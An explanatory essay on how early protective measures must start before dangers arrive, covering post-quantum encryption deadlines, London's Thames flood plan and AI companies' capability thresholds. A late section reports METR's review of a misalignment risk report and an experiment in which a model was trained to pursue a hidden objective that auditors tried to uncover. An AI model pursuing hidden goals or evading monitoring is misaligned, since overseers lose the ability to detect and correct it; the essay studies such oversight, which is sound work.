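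Haste and rivalry are especially likely with AI. If an incident shows that a system is powerful as well as dangerous, a government may decide that it must have one before its rivals do. Fear of a German atomic bomb had that effect in 1941. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a protective response would cut it to 5%, and a race would raise it to 15%. The incident then reduces the risk only if protection is the more likely response. Even a good response may come too late if AI improves so fast that only months separate the first serious incident from an uncontrollable one. The Bank of England noted that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control AI agents, yet development was speeding up.

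In the more successful cases, people had usually planned a response before the event. A NASA group had designed an asteroid search two years before the comet hit Jupiter, and diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958. In August 1945, by contrast, governments had no agreed plan for controlling atomic weapons. When the United States proposed one to the United Nations the following June, the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb.

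## Whether protection can be ready before the danger

A plan made before a disaster helps only if people can carry it out in time. The lead time of a protective measure is the time between the decision to build it and the day it works. The measure fails if its lead time is longer than the time left before the danger arrives, whatever dates the plan gives. For example, a shelter that takes twelve years to build will not be ready for a danger ten years away.

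The latest safe date for the decision is the arrival date minus the lead time. Suppose a planner in 2026 expects a danger in 2040 and needs twelve years to prepare. Work has to start by 2028, which leaves two years to spare. If new evidence moves the expected date to 2036, work should have started in 2024. The danger is still ten years away, but the protection will be late unless someone can shorten the work.

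### Mosca's inequality

Most protective measures only have to work from the day the danger arrives. Encryption has to work earlier, because an eavesdropper can record a message today, store it, and decrypt it years later with a better machine. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that anyone with long-term secrets therefore has to change their encryption well before the present kind fails. The rule known as Mosca's inequality gives the deadline. Data are exposed if

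x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the switch to new encryption will take, and z is the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption.

An organisation might have data that must stay secret for 10 years, need 8 years to switch to a new code, and have an old code that will last 15. The last message under the old code would go out in year 8 and have to stay secret until year 18, three years after the code fails. Messages sent in the first five years would be safe, because their ten years run out by the time the code fails, but those sent in years 5 to 8 would not be. To protect everything, the organisation would have to finish the switch in five years or have started it three years ago.

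If the code lasts only 5 years, the shortfall grows from 3 years to 13. Every message sent under the old code from now on is exposed, and so are the messages of the past five years. Even an instant switch couldn't protect those earlier messages, since eavesdroppers may already have copies. The code also now fails three years before the organisation's switch ends in year 8. During those three years, attackers could read its messages as it sends them and forge its digital signatures, which prove that a payment or a software update is genuine.

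Signatures usually have a later deadline than secrets. An attacker has to forge a signature while people still trust the old code, so recording traffic in advance achieves little. For signatures, x is close to zero, so the switch is in time if y is smaller than z.

### The switch to post-quantum encryption

The effort to replace today's encryption is the best-documented case of dates for protection moving as technology changes, because officials have published deadlines, physicists have published estimates of the machine needed to break that encryption, and experts have answered much the same survey year after year. Broken encryption could expose state secrets and bank accounts, but humanity would survive, so it is not an existential risk.

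Public-key cryptography lets strangers set up a secure connection over an open network. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to undo. To break RSA-2048, a common standard, an attacker would have to find the two prime factors of a 617-digit number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do this efficiently. Nobody has built one that large. Post-quantum cryptography uses different calculations, which researchers believe neither ordinary nor quantum computers can undo.

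The US standards agency, NIST, asked for candidate algorithms in 2016 and published its first finished standards in August 2024. Nearly eight years of lead time passed before anyone had an approved replacement to switch to.

| Announced | Who should switch | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | The United States in general, as far as feasible | 2035 |
| June 2026 | The most important federal systems, for setting up secret keys | End of 2030 |
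| June 2026 | The same systems, for digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 |

The original goal of 2035 comes from the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing* (2022). The two dates set in June 2026 come from a White House executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). The order does not explain why signatures get an extra year, but Mosca's inequality would justify one. National security systems follow a separate schedule. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for these systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027, and that Google has set a 2029 date for its own switch.

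For secret keys, the order cut the time remaining from eight and a half years to four and a half. The earlier deadline does not shorten the work, and only some parts of the order try to speed it up. It tells each agency to put one person in charge and NIST to approve encryption products faster. Other steps have their own waiting times, such as the 180 days officials had just to propose a rule requiring government contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

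The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) attributes the earlier dates to "the reality of the accelerating quantum industry". Some of that acceleration was government policy. Kelley (2026), in *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing*, describes a second order, signed the same day, that directed a national effort to build a useful quantum computer. The president was therefore speeding up both the danger and the protection against it.

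### A machine that keeps getting smaller on paper

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which make frequent errors, so most of the qubits in a code-breaking machine would correct errors in the others. Published estimates of how many qubits it would take to break RSA-2048 encryption have fallen substantially since 2019.

| Published | Qubits needed | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
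| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, each qubit linked to four neighbours |
| May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Ten links per qubit, with crossing connections |
| October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | "Cat qubits" with practically no errors of one main type |

The first reduction came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) combined and streamlined three earlier results, including some of Gidney's own, without assuming better hardware. If, for illustration, the largest machines double in size every two years, needing a twentieth as many qubits saves 4.3 doublings and moves the arrival date almost nine years closer.

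The later reductions are less impressive than they look because they assume different hardware. Babbush, Zalcman, Gidney and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, warn that a smaller machine with more demanding parts may be harder to build than a larger one with simpler parts. They consider half a million qubits on a flat grid the more feasible way to break elliptic-curve encryption, the other widely used kind. The lowest estimate in the table, from Londe's *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), assumes qubits that go about a hundred years between bit-flips, one type of error. If they go only an hour, the machine needs about 45,000 qubits. Real chips also have defective qubits, and Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's figure assumes none.

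Gidney saw no way to reduce the requirement to a hundred thousand qubits under the 2025 assumptions, and he did not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030. He still supported a NIST draft that would discourage the old encryption after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. He explained, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." The same reasoning applies to any date that could move.

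Expert forecasts have moved in the same direction as the estimates. In 2015, Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance that somebody would break RSA-2048 by 2026 and an even chance by 2031. The yearly survey he later helped run asks experts to pick ranges of probability, so it produces a cautious and a generous average. The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (dated March 2026), puts the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. Two editions earlier, the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* gave a cautious fifteen-year figure of 33%. The latest survey had just 26 respondents, so small yearly changes mean little, but a rise from 33% to 51% is large.

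With these probabilities, Mosca's inequality gives a chance of exposure instead of a yes or no. If an organisation must keep its secrets for ten years and needs eight years to switch to new encryption, its old encryption has to last eighteen years. The chance that it won't is at least 51–70%. Even if the organisation could switch overnight, the old encryption would have to last ten years, and the risk of exposure would be 28–49%.

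### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. The release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), mentioned quantum computers but also gave a new reason, which was that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected some encryption already in use. American and British officials said there was no immediate threat.

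Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies did not say which algorithms were affected and are withholding their methods. NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, rather than "several years out", starting with critical systems.

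Estimates of z based on counting qubits considered only one way to break the code. The old encryption lasts until the first successful attack of any kind, so a second method of attack can only make that date earlier. If mathematical discoveries had a 20% chance of breaking a given code within ten years, independently of quantum computers, the total chance of a break in that period would rise from the survey's 28–49% to 42–59%. The 20% is invented, and outsiders have little basis for a better number while the details are secret.

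Lead time also depends on who is doing the work. The two software companies, which are rich and have thousands of engineers, now expect to finish in about seven months, while NIST has until the end of 2027 to complete only a pilot project on some of its own systems. The hardest cases are machines that nobody can update. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The lead time for such equipment is the time its owner takes to replace it.

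The replacement may not last forever either. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had published research on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards. According to Otto, the company said the method did not break them in practice but left it somewhat less confident in their long-term security. (Otto's article linked the NSA's advisory to this research, but according to the joint statement, the advisory referred to the other, unpublished weaknesses.) Security specialists therefore recommend "crypto-agility", which means knowing where an organisation uses encryption and being able to replace it without rebuilding the systems around it. This takes extra work now but shortens the lead time of every later switch.

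### Why faster research may not bring faster protection

A general acceleration of technology would speed up protection as much as danger, and so be harmless, only if both consisted of the same kind of work. Suppose a protective programme takes 20 years, 10 for research and 10 for negotiation, construction and training. If research becomes ten times faster, it takes one year and the whole programme still takes 11. Even infinitely fast research would only reduce the total to 10.

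Suppose also that the danger is 25 years away and that nothing but research stands in its way.

| Speed of research | Years until the danger | Years until protection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 25 | 20 | 5 years early |
| 1.5 times | 16.7 | 16.7 | None |
| 2 times | 12.5 | 15 | 2.5 years late |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 11 | 8.5 years late |

An acceleration of only 50% uses up the whole five-year margin. The contrast is rarely this stark, because real dangers also require factories and money. But a plan is at risk whenever research makes up a larger share of the work on the danger than of the work on the protection.

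Some stages of Covid-19 vaccine development went much faster than others. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The US regulator authorised it on 18 December. Trials and manufacturing took up almost all of those eleven months, although both went unusually fast, so an instant design would have saved only two days.

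Treaties can take far longer. Diplomats in Geneva set up a working group on a chemical weapons ban in 1980, agreed on a text in 1992, and saw the treaty take effect in 1997. Members had ten years to destroy their stocks, but the United States did not finish until July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. Better chemistry would have sped up the destruction a little, but it would hardly have shortened the twelve years of talks.

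New institutions take time to set up and more time to become effective. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and it opened in July 1957. The rules that let its inspectors check all the nuclear material in a country without nuclear weapons date from the early 1970s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Construction times vary even more. Norway built its Arctic seed vault in under two years. Finland set a timetable for burying its nuclear waste in 1983, started digging in 2004, and was still doing trial runs without radioactive fuel in 2024.

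None of these durations is fixed. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and by September 1987 governments had signed the Montreal Protocol against the chemicals responsible. Governments had been negotiating before the discovery, and substitutes for the chemicals were within reach. AI could also do some of the slow work, such as finding and replacing old encryption in millions of lines of code. But parliaments would still have to ratify treaties, and rivals would still have to trust each other's inspectors. Turchin's low-technology defences, such as bans and stronger international bodies, consist largely of steps like these.

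### Asteroid surveys, where the danger keeps its distance

Protection against asteroids can fall behind schedule without the danger coming any sooner. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. When the deadline came, astronomers had found about 40% of an estimated 25,000. By 2025 they had found around 45%.

Much of the rest will have to wait for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA plans to launch in late 2027 at the earliest. NASA expects to find about two-thirds of the objects within five years of launch and 90% after about ten to twelve years, so the survey will probably reach 90% in the late 2030s. The new Rubin Observatory in Chile could bring that date forward. Either way, the survey will be almost two decades late, mainly because Congress set the goal long before anyone paid for a telescope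 that could meet it.

The risk from this delay is small and fairly easy to estimate. An object of 140 metres or more hits the Earth about once in 20,000 years. Completing the survey would raise the share of known objects by about 45 percentage points, so each year of delay carries a chance of roughly 0.45 ÷ 20,000, or 1 in 44,000, that an object the survey would have found hits without warning. Over 20 years, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. This is an upper limit on the chance that a finished survey would have prevented harm, because astronomers keep finding objects in the meantime and a warning helps only if someone can then deflect the object or evacuate the area.

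An impact of this size could destroy a large city or devastate a region, but it would not threaten humanity. Astronomers have already found about 95% of the objects more than a kilometre across, which are the ones that could cause a global disaster.

A year's delay in asteroid defense adds about the same risk whenever it happens, because technology does not change how often asteroids arrive. With AI or encryption, a year's delay may do no harm if the danger is still far off and a great deal of harm if the danger arrives during that year. Suppose advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving in a given year, and arrival without some essential protection has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Going without the protection for that year then carries a 1% risk, more than 400 times the yearly figure for asteroids, and the outcome would be far worse.

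### Changing the order of arrival

Nobody can say when a dangerous technology will arrive, but planners can try to control what arrives before it. In 2002, Bostrom proposed speeding up the technologies that protect against existential risks and holding back the ones that create them, which he called "differential technological development". A vaccine platform ready two years before engineered pandemics become easy to cause protects people whether those two years fall in the 2020s or the 2050s.

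In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues grouped the technologies worth speeding up according to how they reduce risk. Some make a dangerous technology safer, as better containment does for a laboratory. Others defend against its harms, as a vaccine does, and a third group replaces it with something less dangerous that does the same job.

In the example of the 20-year programme, starting the slow half early helps more than doubling the speed of the protective research. If the slow work begins only after the research ends, protection stays ahead of the danger until research in general speeds up by a factor of 1.5. Doubling the speed of the protective research raises that limit to 2. Starting the slow work on the first day, alongside the research, shortens the whole programme to 10 years and raises the limit to 2.5. This is possible only when the slow work does not depend on the research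 results. In 2020, for example, governments paid to manufacture several vaccines before they knew which ones worked, and accepted that some of the money would be wasted.

The main objection to differential development is that many technologies serve both attack and defence. Even asteroid protection has this problem, as the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994, because anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Harmless asteroids pass nearby far more often than dangerous ones, so Sagan and Ostro thought that developing deflection long before it was needed might add more risk than it removed. Finding asteroids carries much less of this risk than deflecting them, which is a reason to fund telescopes first.

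The AI models that found weaknesses in encryption are a current example. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding such weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is sound if adversaries would have found the weaknesses soon anyway. But adversaries also learn from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find, and roughly what kind of tool found them.

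Whether knowledge of a weakness in encryption helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on how long the encryption takes to replace. Attackers can use the weakness as soon as they understand it, but defenders aren't protected until they have finished replacing the old encryption. A secret warning may well come early enough for a company that can switch in seven months, but it is much less useful to a hospital or power grid whose equipment will stay in place for fifteen years.

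## Fixed deadlines and dates that depend on conditions

A hospital that needs fifteen years to replace its equipment has to start before anyone can say when the old encryption will fail. It can start by a deadline, which sets the date whatever the risk turns out to be by then, or on a trigger, an observable condition that could be met at any time. The American order to change the keys of important federal systems by the end of 2030 is a deadline, because it applies however capable quantum computers are by then. An order to begin the change once a quantum computer had factored a 1,000-bit number would have been a trigger, and probably a poor one, since a machine that capable might be only a year or two from breaking the encryption in use.

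*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008) explains how engineers planning London's flood defences worked out how early a trigger has to come. They monitor an indicator such as sea level, project when it will reach the threshold at which a new defence must be working, and subtract the lead time. They call the resulting date a decision point and recompute it as measurements come in. Suppose the sea is 300 mm below the threshold and rising by 6 mm a year, and a new barrier has a lead time of 30 years. The sea will reach the threshold in 50 years, so the decision can wait for 20. Five years later, 270 mm remain, but the rise has just sped up to 10 mm a year. The threshold is now 27 years away, so the decision is already three years late, although the planners had expected to have another 15 years to make it.

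### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood plan is a well-documented case of this rule in use. A flood there could be a national disaster, though not an existential one. Walls along the river hold back ordinary high tides. When a North Sea storm pushes the tide higher, the Environment Agency, England's public body for flood defence, closes the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates in east London. The walls downstream of the gates have to be higher because nothing else keeps the storm tide out.

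The Environment Agency published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The plan tracks ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the operation of the Thames Barrier, people and property, erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the river, and attitudes to flood risk. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reviews each of them. The main thresholds depend on only two of the indicators, extreme water levels and Barrier closures.

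The table combines the thresholds from a fact sheet for *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) with the old and new dates. The "thousand-year level" is the water level that a storm tide has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any year.

| Measure | Threshold | Date in the original plan | Date since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the downstream walls | Thousand-year level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
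| Raise the upstream walls | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the future of the Barrier | Decision point for the next row | 2050 | 2040 |
| Upgrade or replace the Barrier, raise the downstream walls again | Thousand-year level at the Barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream walls again | 50 closures a year once more | 2100 | 2090 |
| Open a barrier with locks for ships, able to close on many ordinary tides | 50 closures a year, with the walls at their practical limit | 2135 | 2120 |

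Fifty closures is the limit because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates. With higher walls upstream, the agency can let higher tides through, so it closes the Barrier less often.

The dates in this plan are forecasts of when the river will reach the thresholds. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that if the projections change, the agency will move the dates but keep the thresholds.

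### What moved the Thames dates

The largest shift in the near-term dates, fifteen years for the upstream walls, was not based on the number of Barrier closures. By 2021 the Environment Agency had found no statistically significant increase in closures, and the number varies widely from year to year. In most years since 1982 the Barrier has closed five times or fewer, but it closed 50 times, the threshold figure, in the stormy year from mid-2013 to mid-2014.

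The date moved because the agency changed its calculation. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe a model that simulates many possible futures with different storm surges, tidal cycles and river flows. They attribute the new date to updated climate data and to peaks in tidal cycles that last several years. The agency had also adopted a higher starting level for the spring tides. If it had waited for a clear trend in the closures, the date in the plan would still be 2065.

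The date for the downstream walls stayed at 2040 after two revisions. The Environment Agency now assumes a faster rise in sea level, but better data put today's storm tides lower than it had thought. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* also raises the planning time from 5 years to between 10 and 15, so planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030, when it could once have waited until 2035.

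The review also left the Barrier's own date of 2070 unchanged. According to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan had assumed. But the agency moved the decision forward from 2050 to 2040 because it had concluded that it needed thirty years' notice for a new barrier instead of twenty, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction.

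Even thirty years may be too few. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to the Greenwich Wire (2026), this is because the gates close more often than expected and a replacement could take as long as 30 years to build. The planners' rule would then put the decision between 2020 and 2030, but the plan allows until 2040. Rosanes notes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that ministers may have to decide almost at once.

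The newspaper also reported that closures should reach 50 a year by 2035. If that figure is an average, closures will reach the threshold for higher upstream walls fifteen years before the 2050 deadline. Some officials doubt that they can get so many riverside landowners to cooperate. The agency plans to stop using the Barrier against river floods in west London by 2035, which would reduce closures and could delay the threshold a little.

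The agency has also kept its plan flexible. It reviews the indicators every five years, and *An adaptation pathway in action* explains that a review can trigger a full revision before the usual ten years are up. The agency is keeping every design for the future Barrier open and wants to secure rights to the land for all of them by 2050. Securing land before choosing a site is an added expense, but it shortens the later lead time by years.

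According to a University of Southampton project, plans of this kind work only if somebody detects an acceleration and acts on it promptly, and if enough lead time remains. The Thames planners are unusually well placed to meet the first condition. Their sea-level record goes back to 1911, the sea has recently risen by 3.6 mm a year, and nobody has an incentive to misread the tide gauges.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

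The leading AI companies also tie their plans to conditions. Their safety frameworks define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One common threshold is the ability to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The safeguards include security against theft of the model and filters that block such help.

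The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. Until early 2026, the company promised not to train or release a model beyond a threshold unless the matching safeguards were in place. The policy's third version, of February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds two things tied to the calendar, a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. The company describes the roadmap's targets as public goals on which it will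 grade itself, rather than firm commitments.

The Thames rule shows how much warning such a threshold needs. In the worst case, a model reaches the warning level just after a test, so models must take at least as long to get from the warning level to the dangerous one as the company takes to run the next test, analyse the results and put the safeguard in place. Suppose a company tests every six months, takes three months to analyse the results, and needs nine months to improve its security. The warning level must then be eighteen months of progress below the dangerous one. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that is 21 points. If progress becomes twice as fast, models cover those 21 points in nine months, and the security improvements are finished nine months too late.

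A company can avoid some of this delay by tightening safeguards before it has confirmed that a model is dangerous. The best example so far of a capability trigger working is from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, its AI Safety Level 3, for the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but it acted because it could no longer rule this out. It could act on the day of release because it had prepared the safeguards beforehand.

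The same episode shows the weakness of self-imposed rules. Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for Level 3 so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The change may have been reasonable, since few companies could stop a skilled and determined employee. But loosening a requirement days before it applies gives outsiders little reason to rely on the next one. OpenAI's framework already allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

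Even a numerical threshold leaves room for interpretation, as the disagreement over Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold shows. The threshold requires a doubling, and METR's estimates of the company's speedup range from below that to above it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of 20 October 2026 is the best recent evidence on whether anyone would notice if the risk rose. It examined what Anthropic had written about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

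In a report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic put the risk that autonomous actions by misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, in a report covering the period up to 15 July, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but added that the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the rise reflects a change in the models and how much a change in judgement. The Thames engineers have a similar problem interpreting noisy closure data, but their threshold is numerical.

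METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because it thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

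This is worrying for any plan that relies on a trigger. If limited capability keeps the risk low, that protection weakens as models improve, whatever happens to the safeguards. The rating applied to the models of mid-July, and METR's review came out 97 days later. At the recent rate, models gain almost four points on the Epoch index in that time, and more if Anthropic has doubled its pace.

The review is a judgement by experts and does not measure how often a dangerous model would go unnoticed. Experiments can measure this on a small scale. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but one that could question the model without access to its internal workings or training data did not. The result suggests that detection is possible but depends on how much investigators can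 see. A flaw that researchers planted may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident or one that a more capable model was trying to hide.

METR's access to withheld material is an argument for having outsiders check a trigger, because without METR, readers of the public report would have trusted the monitoring more than they should have.

### The case for a date on the calendar

Anyone can check whether a deadline has passed, even without access to a company's models or staff. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft and said a revised version would follow within three months. When that period ended in May without a revised version, a watchdog group immediately pointed out the missed deadline. xAI published its framework in August.

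A deadline also helps people inside an institution plan. A manager can use it to ask for money and to refuse distractions, which is harder with a threshold that may be two or ten years away. But the xAI deadline covered only the publication of a document, and a company can publish a weak framework on time. Deadlines work best when the thing due is itself the protection, as with new encryption keys.

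A fixed deadline can also be set for the wrong date. If the danger arrives before the deadline, people who are on schedule will still be unprotected, and being on schedule may have made them feel safe. If the deadline comes before the work is possible, they will either meet it with inadequate work or persuade someone to postpone it.

The European Union moved a fixed deadline in its AI Act of 2024. The act's strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Similar rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices were to follow a year later. Companies would have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. But the technical standards for complying with the rules fell behind schedule and would not have been ready by the first date.

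In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the rules for uses such as hiring apply six months after it confirmed that adequate standards or other guidance existed, and the rules for products twelve months after. The two sets of rules would apply by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, even without a confirmation. A confirmation would therefore have brought the first set into force earlier only if it came before June 2027.

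The European Parliament and the member states' governments rejected the condition. In May 2026 they agreed to keep the Commission's two latest dates as fixed deadlines. This delays the rules by sixteen months for uses such as hiring and by twelve months for products, whether or not the standards are ready.

Both versions had good arguments in their favor. The trigger would have spared companies from guessing what a missing standard would require, and brought the rules in sooner if the standards had been finished early. But a company can't easily plan a two-year compliance project when the starting date depends on a decision by officials that may leave it only six months. Industry experts also help write the standards, so the condition would have given some regulated companies influence over when the rules began. With fixed dates, slow standards hurt companies more than they delay the rules.

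The episode weakens the claim that deadlines are binding. Lawmakers moved this one when it became inconvenient, and they can do so again. Still, they needed a public proposal and the consent of two institutions, while Anthropic needed only its own approval to rewrite its safety policy.

### Triggers with a latest date

The Commission proposed that the protection start when a condition is met or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. This design deserves a better reputation than its rejection suggests. The condition allows the protection to start early if the danger comes sooner than expected, and the date ensures that it starts even if nobody notices that the condition has been met.

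A small example shows the gain. Suppose a danger is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2030 to the end of 2039. Protection takes two years to build, and there is a 70% chance that people will recognise a warning sign in time, whichever year the danger arrives.

| Rule for starting work | Chance that protection is ready in time |
|---|---|
| Start at the beginning of 2033 | 50% |
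| Start when the warning sign appears | 70% |
| Start at whichever comes first | 85% |

The deadline alone covers the half of cases in which the danger arrives in 2035 or later, and the trigger catches 70% of the rest. However, with a deadline, some work starts years before anyone needs it. If people recognise the warning only 30% of the time, which METR's doubts make more plausible, the trigger alone covers 30% of cases and the combination covers 65%. The deadline is therefore more valuable when the trigger is less reliable.

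Anthropic once used this design for testing. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, it would reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of improvements from further training and better ways of using the model, whichever came first. A large increase in compute would bring the test forward, but Anthropic would eventually have to test the model even without that increase. The Thames reviews serve the same purpose but take place only every five years.

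A plan can also set a deadline for the decision instead of the finished protection. The Thames plan sets a 2040 deadline for deciding on the Barrier. After the August reports, an obvious improvement would be to add an earlier trigger, such as requiring a decision within a year if average closures pass a number well below 50. That number would have to be low enough to leave the full thirty years for construction.

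A rule that lifts a restriction should instead let the condition delay the date. If a government pauses a dangerous technology until it has a reliable safety test, a latest date would end the pause even if no such test existed. AI 2040, for example, has conditions for resuming AI development. But if a pause has no end date, the people who judge whether the condition has been met will face growing pressure to decide that it has.

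## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Organisations that have set a deadline or trigger for starting a protective measure must still decide how to divide money and staff between measures that would help if advanced AI arrived in two years and measures that need ten or fifteen years to produce results. Few organisations can fully fund and staff both.

### When an hour of work is worth most

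Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) described five effects that make the value of work depend on when people do it. Only one of them, nearsightedness, favours late work. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe. She would have chosen better by waiting if it then turns out that AI was not the most serious risk, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

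Course setting is more valuable when done early. If the people concerned about existential risk are training specialists in one danger when they need generalists, they will train more of the wrong specialists every year until somebody notices. Self-improvement is also more valuable early, because a degree is more useful at the start of a career than near the end. Likewise, an organisation gains more from improving its management early, or from doing anything early that makes it less likely to collapse.

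Growth, the fourth effect, means using work now to produce more work later. Money that earns a few per cent a year above inflation buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can do better because recruits find further recruits. Ord thought an hour spent on it early could well yield a hundred hours later. The growth levels off once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and a movement that expands too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

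The last effect is serial depth. However many builders there are, they can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and deep research may also consist of steps that have to be done in order. This favours an early start, but Ord was least sure of this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord roughly guessed that specific research done in 2014 could be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable if done in 2014 rather than later. He therefore suggested starting with recruitment and course setting, then building flexible resources such as money and influence, and leaving most of the specialised technical work for last.

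That order was based on a forecast that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. In the expert survey Ord used, the median date for even odds of human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers who took part. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and even Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038. By the essay's reasoning, much of the time for recruitment has passed and the time for technical work has begun.

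Some readers thought direct work should have started sooner in any case. In the discussion under the copy posted by the Global Priorities Project, one commenter argued that interesting research attracts researchers, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. Ord had allowed for some early research for similar reasons. The commenter also pointed out that a movement might disband before using its savings. Something similar happened to one large funder. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimated that funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had grown by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, and named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role. The FTX cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, and its foundation's grants stopped.

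### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Ord's essay mostly treated the danger as decades away. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked what changes when the date is uncertain. The paper considered two cases, in which AI arrives either "soon" (within twenty years) or "later" (in the fifty years after that).

The main assumption is about difficulty. Nobody knows even roughly how hard it is to make AI safe, so the effort needed could be ten units or ten thousand. Each doubling of total effort then adds about the same chance of success. Economists call this logarithmic returns. An extra unit of work adds less when other people are already doing a lot, and its value in either case is

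value = p × n ÷ r

Here p is the probability of the case, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work people will do on the problem before they need the answer.

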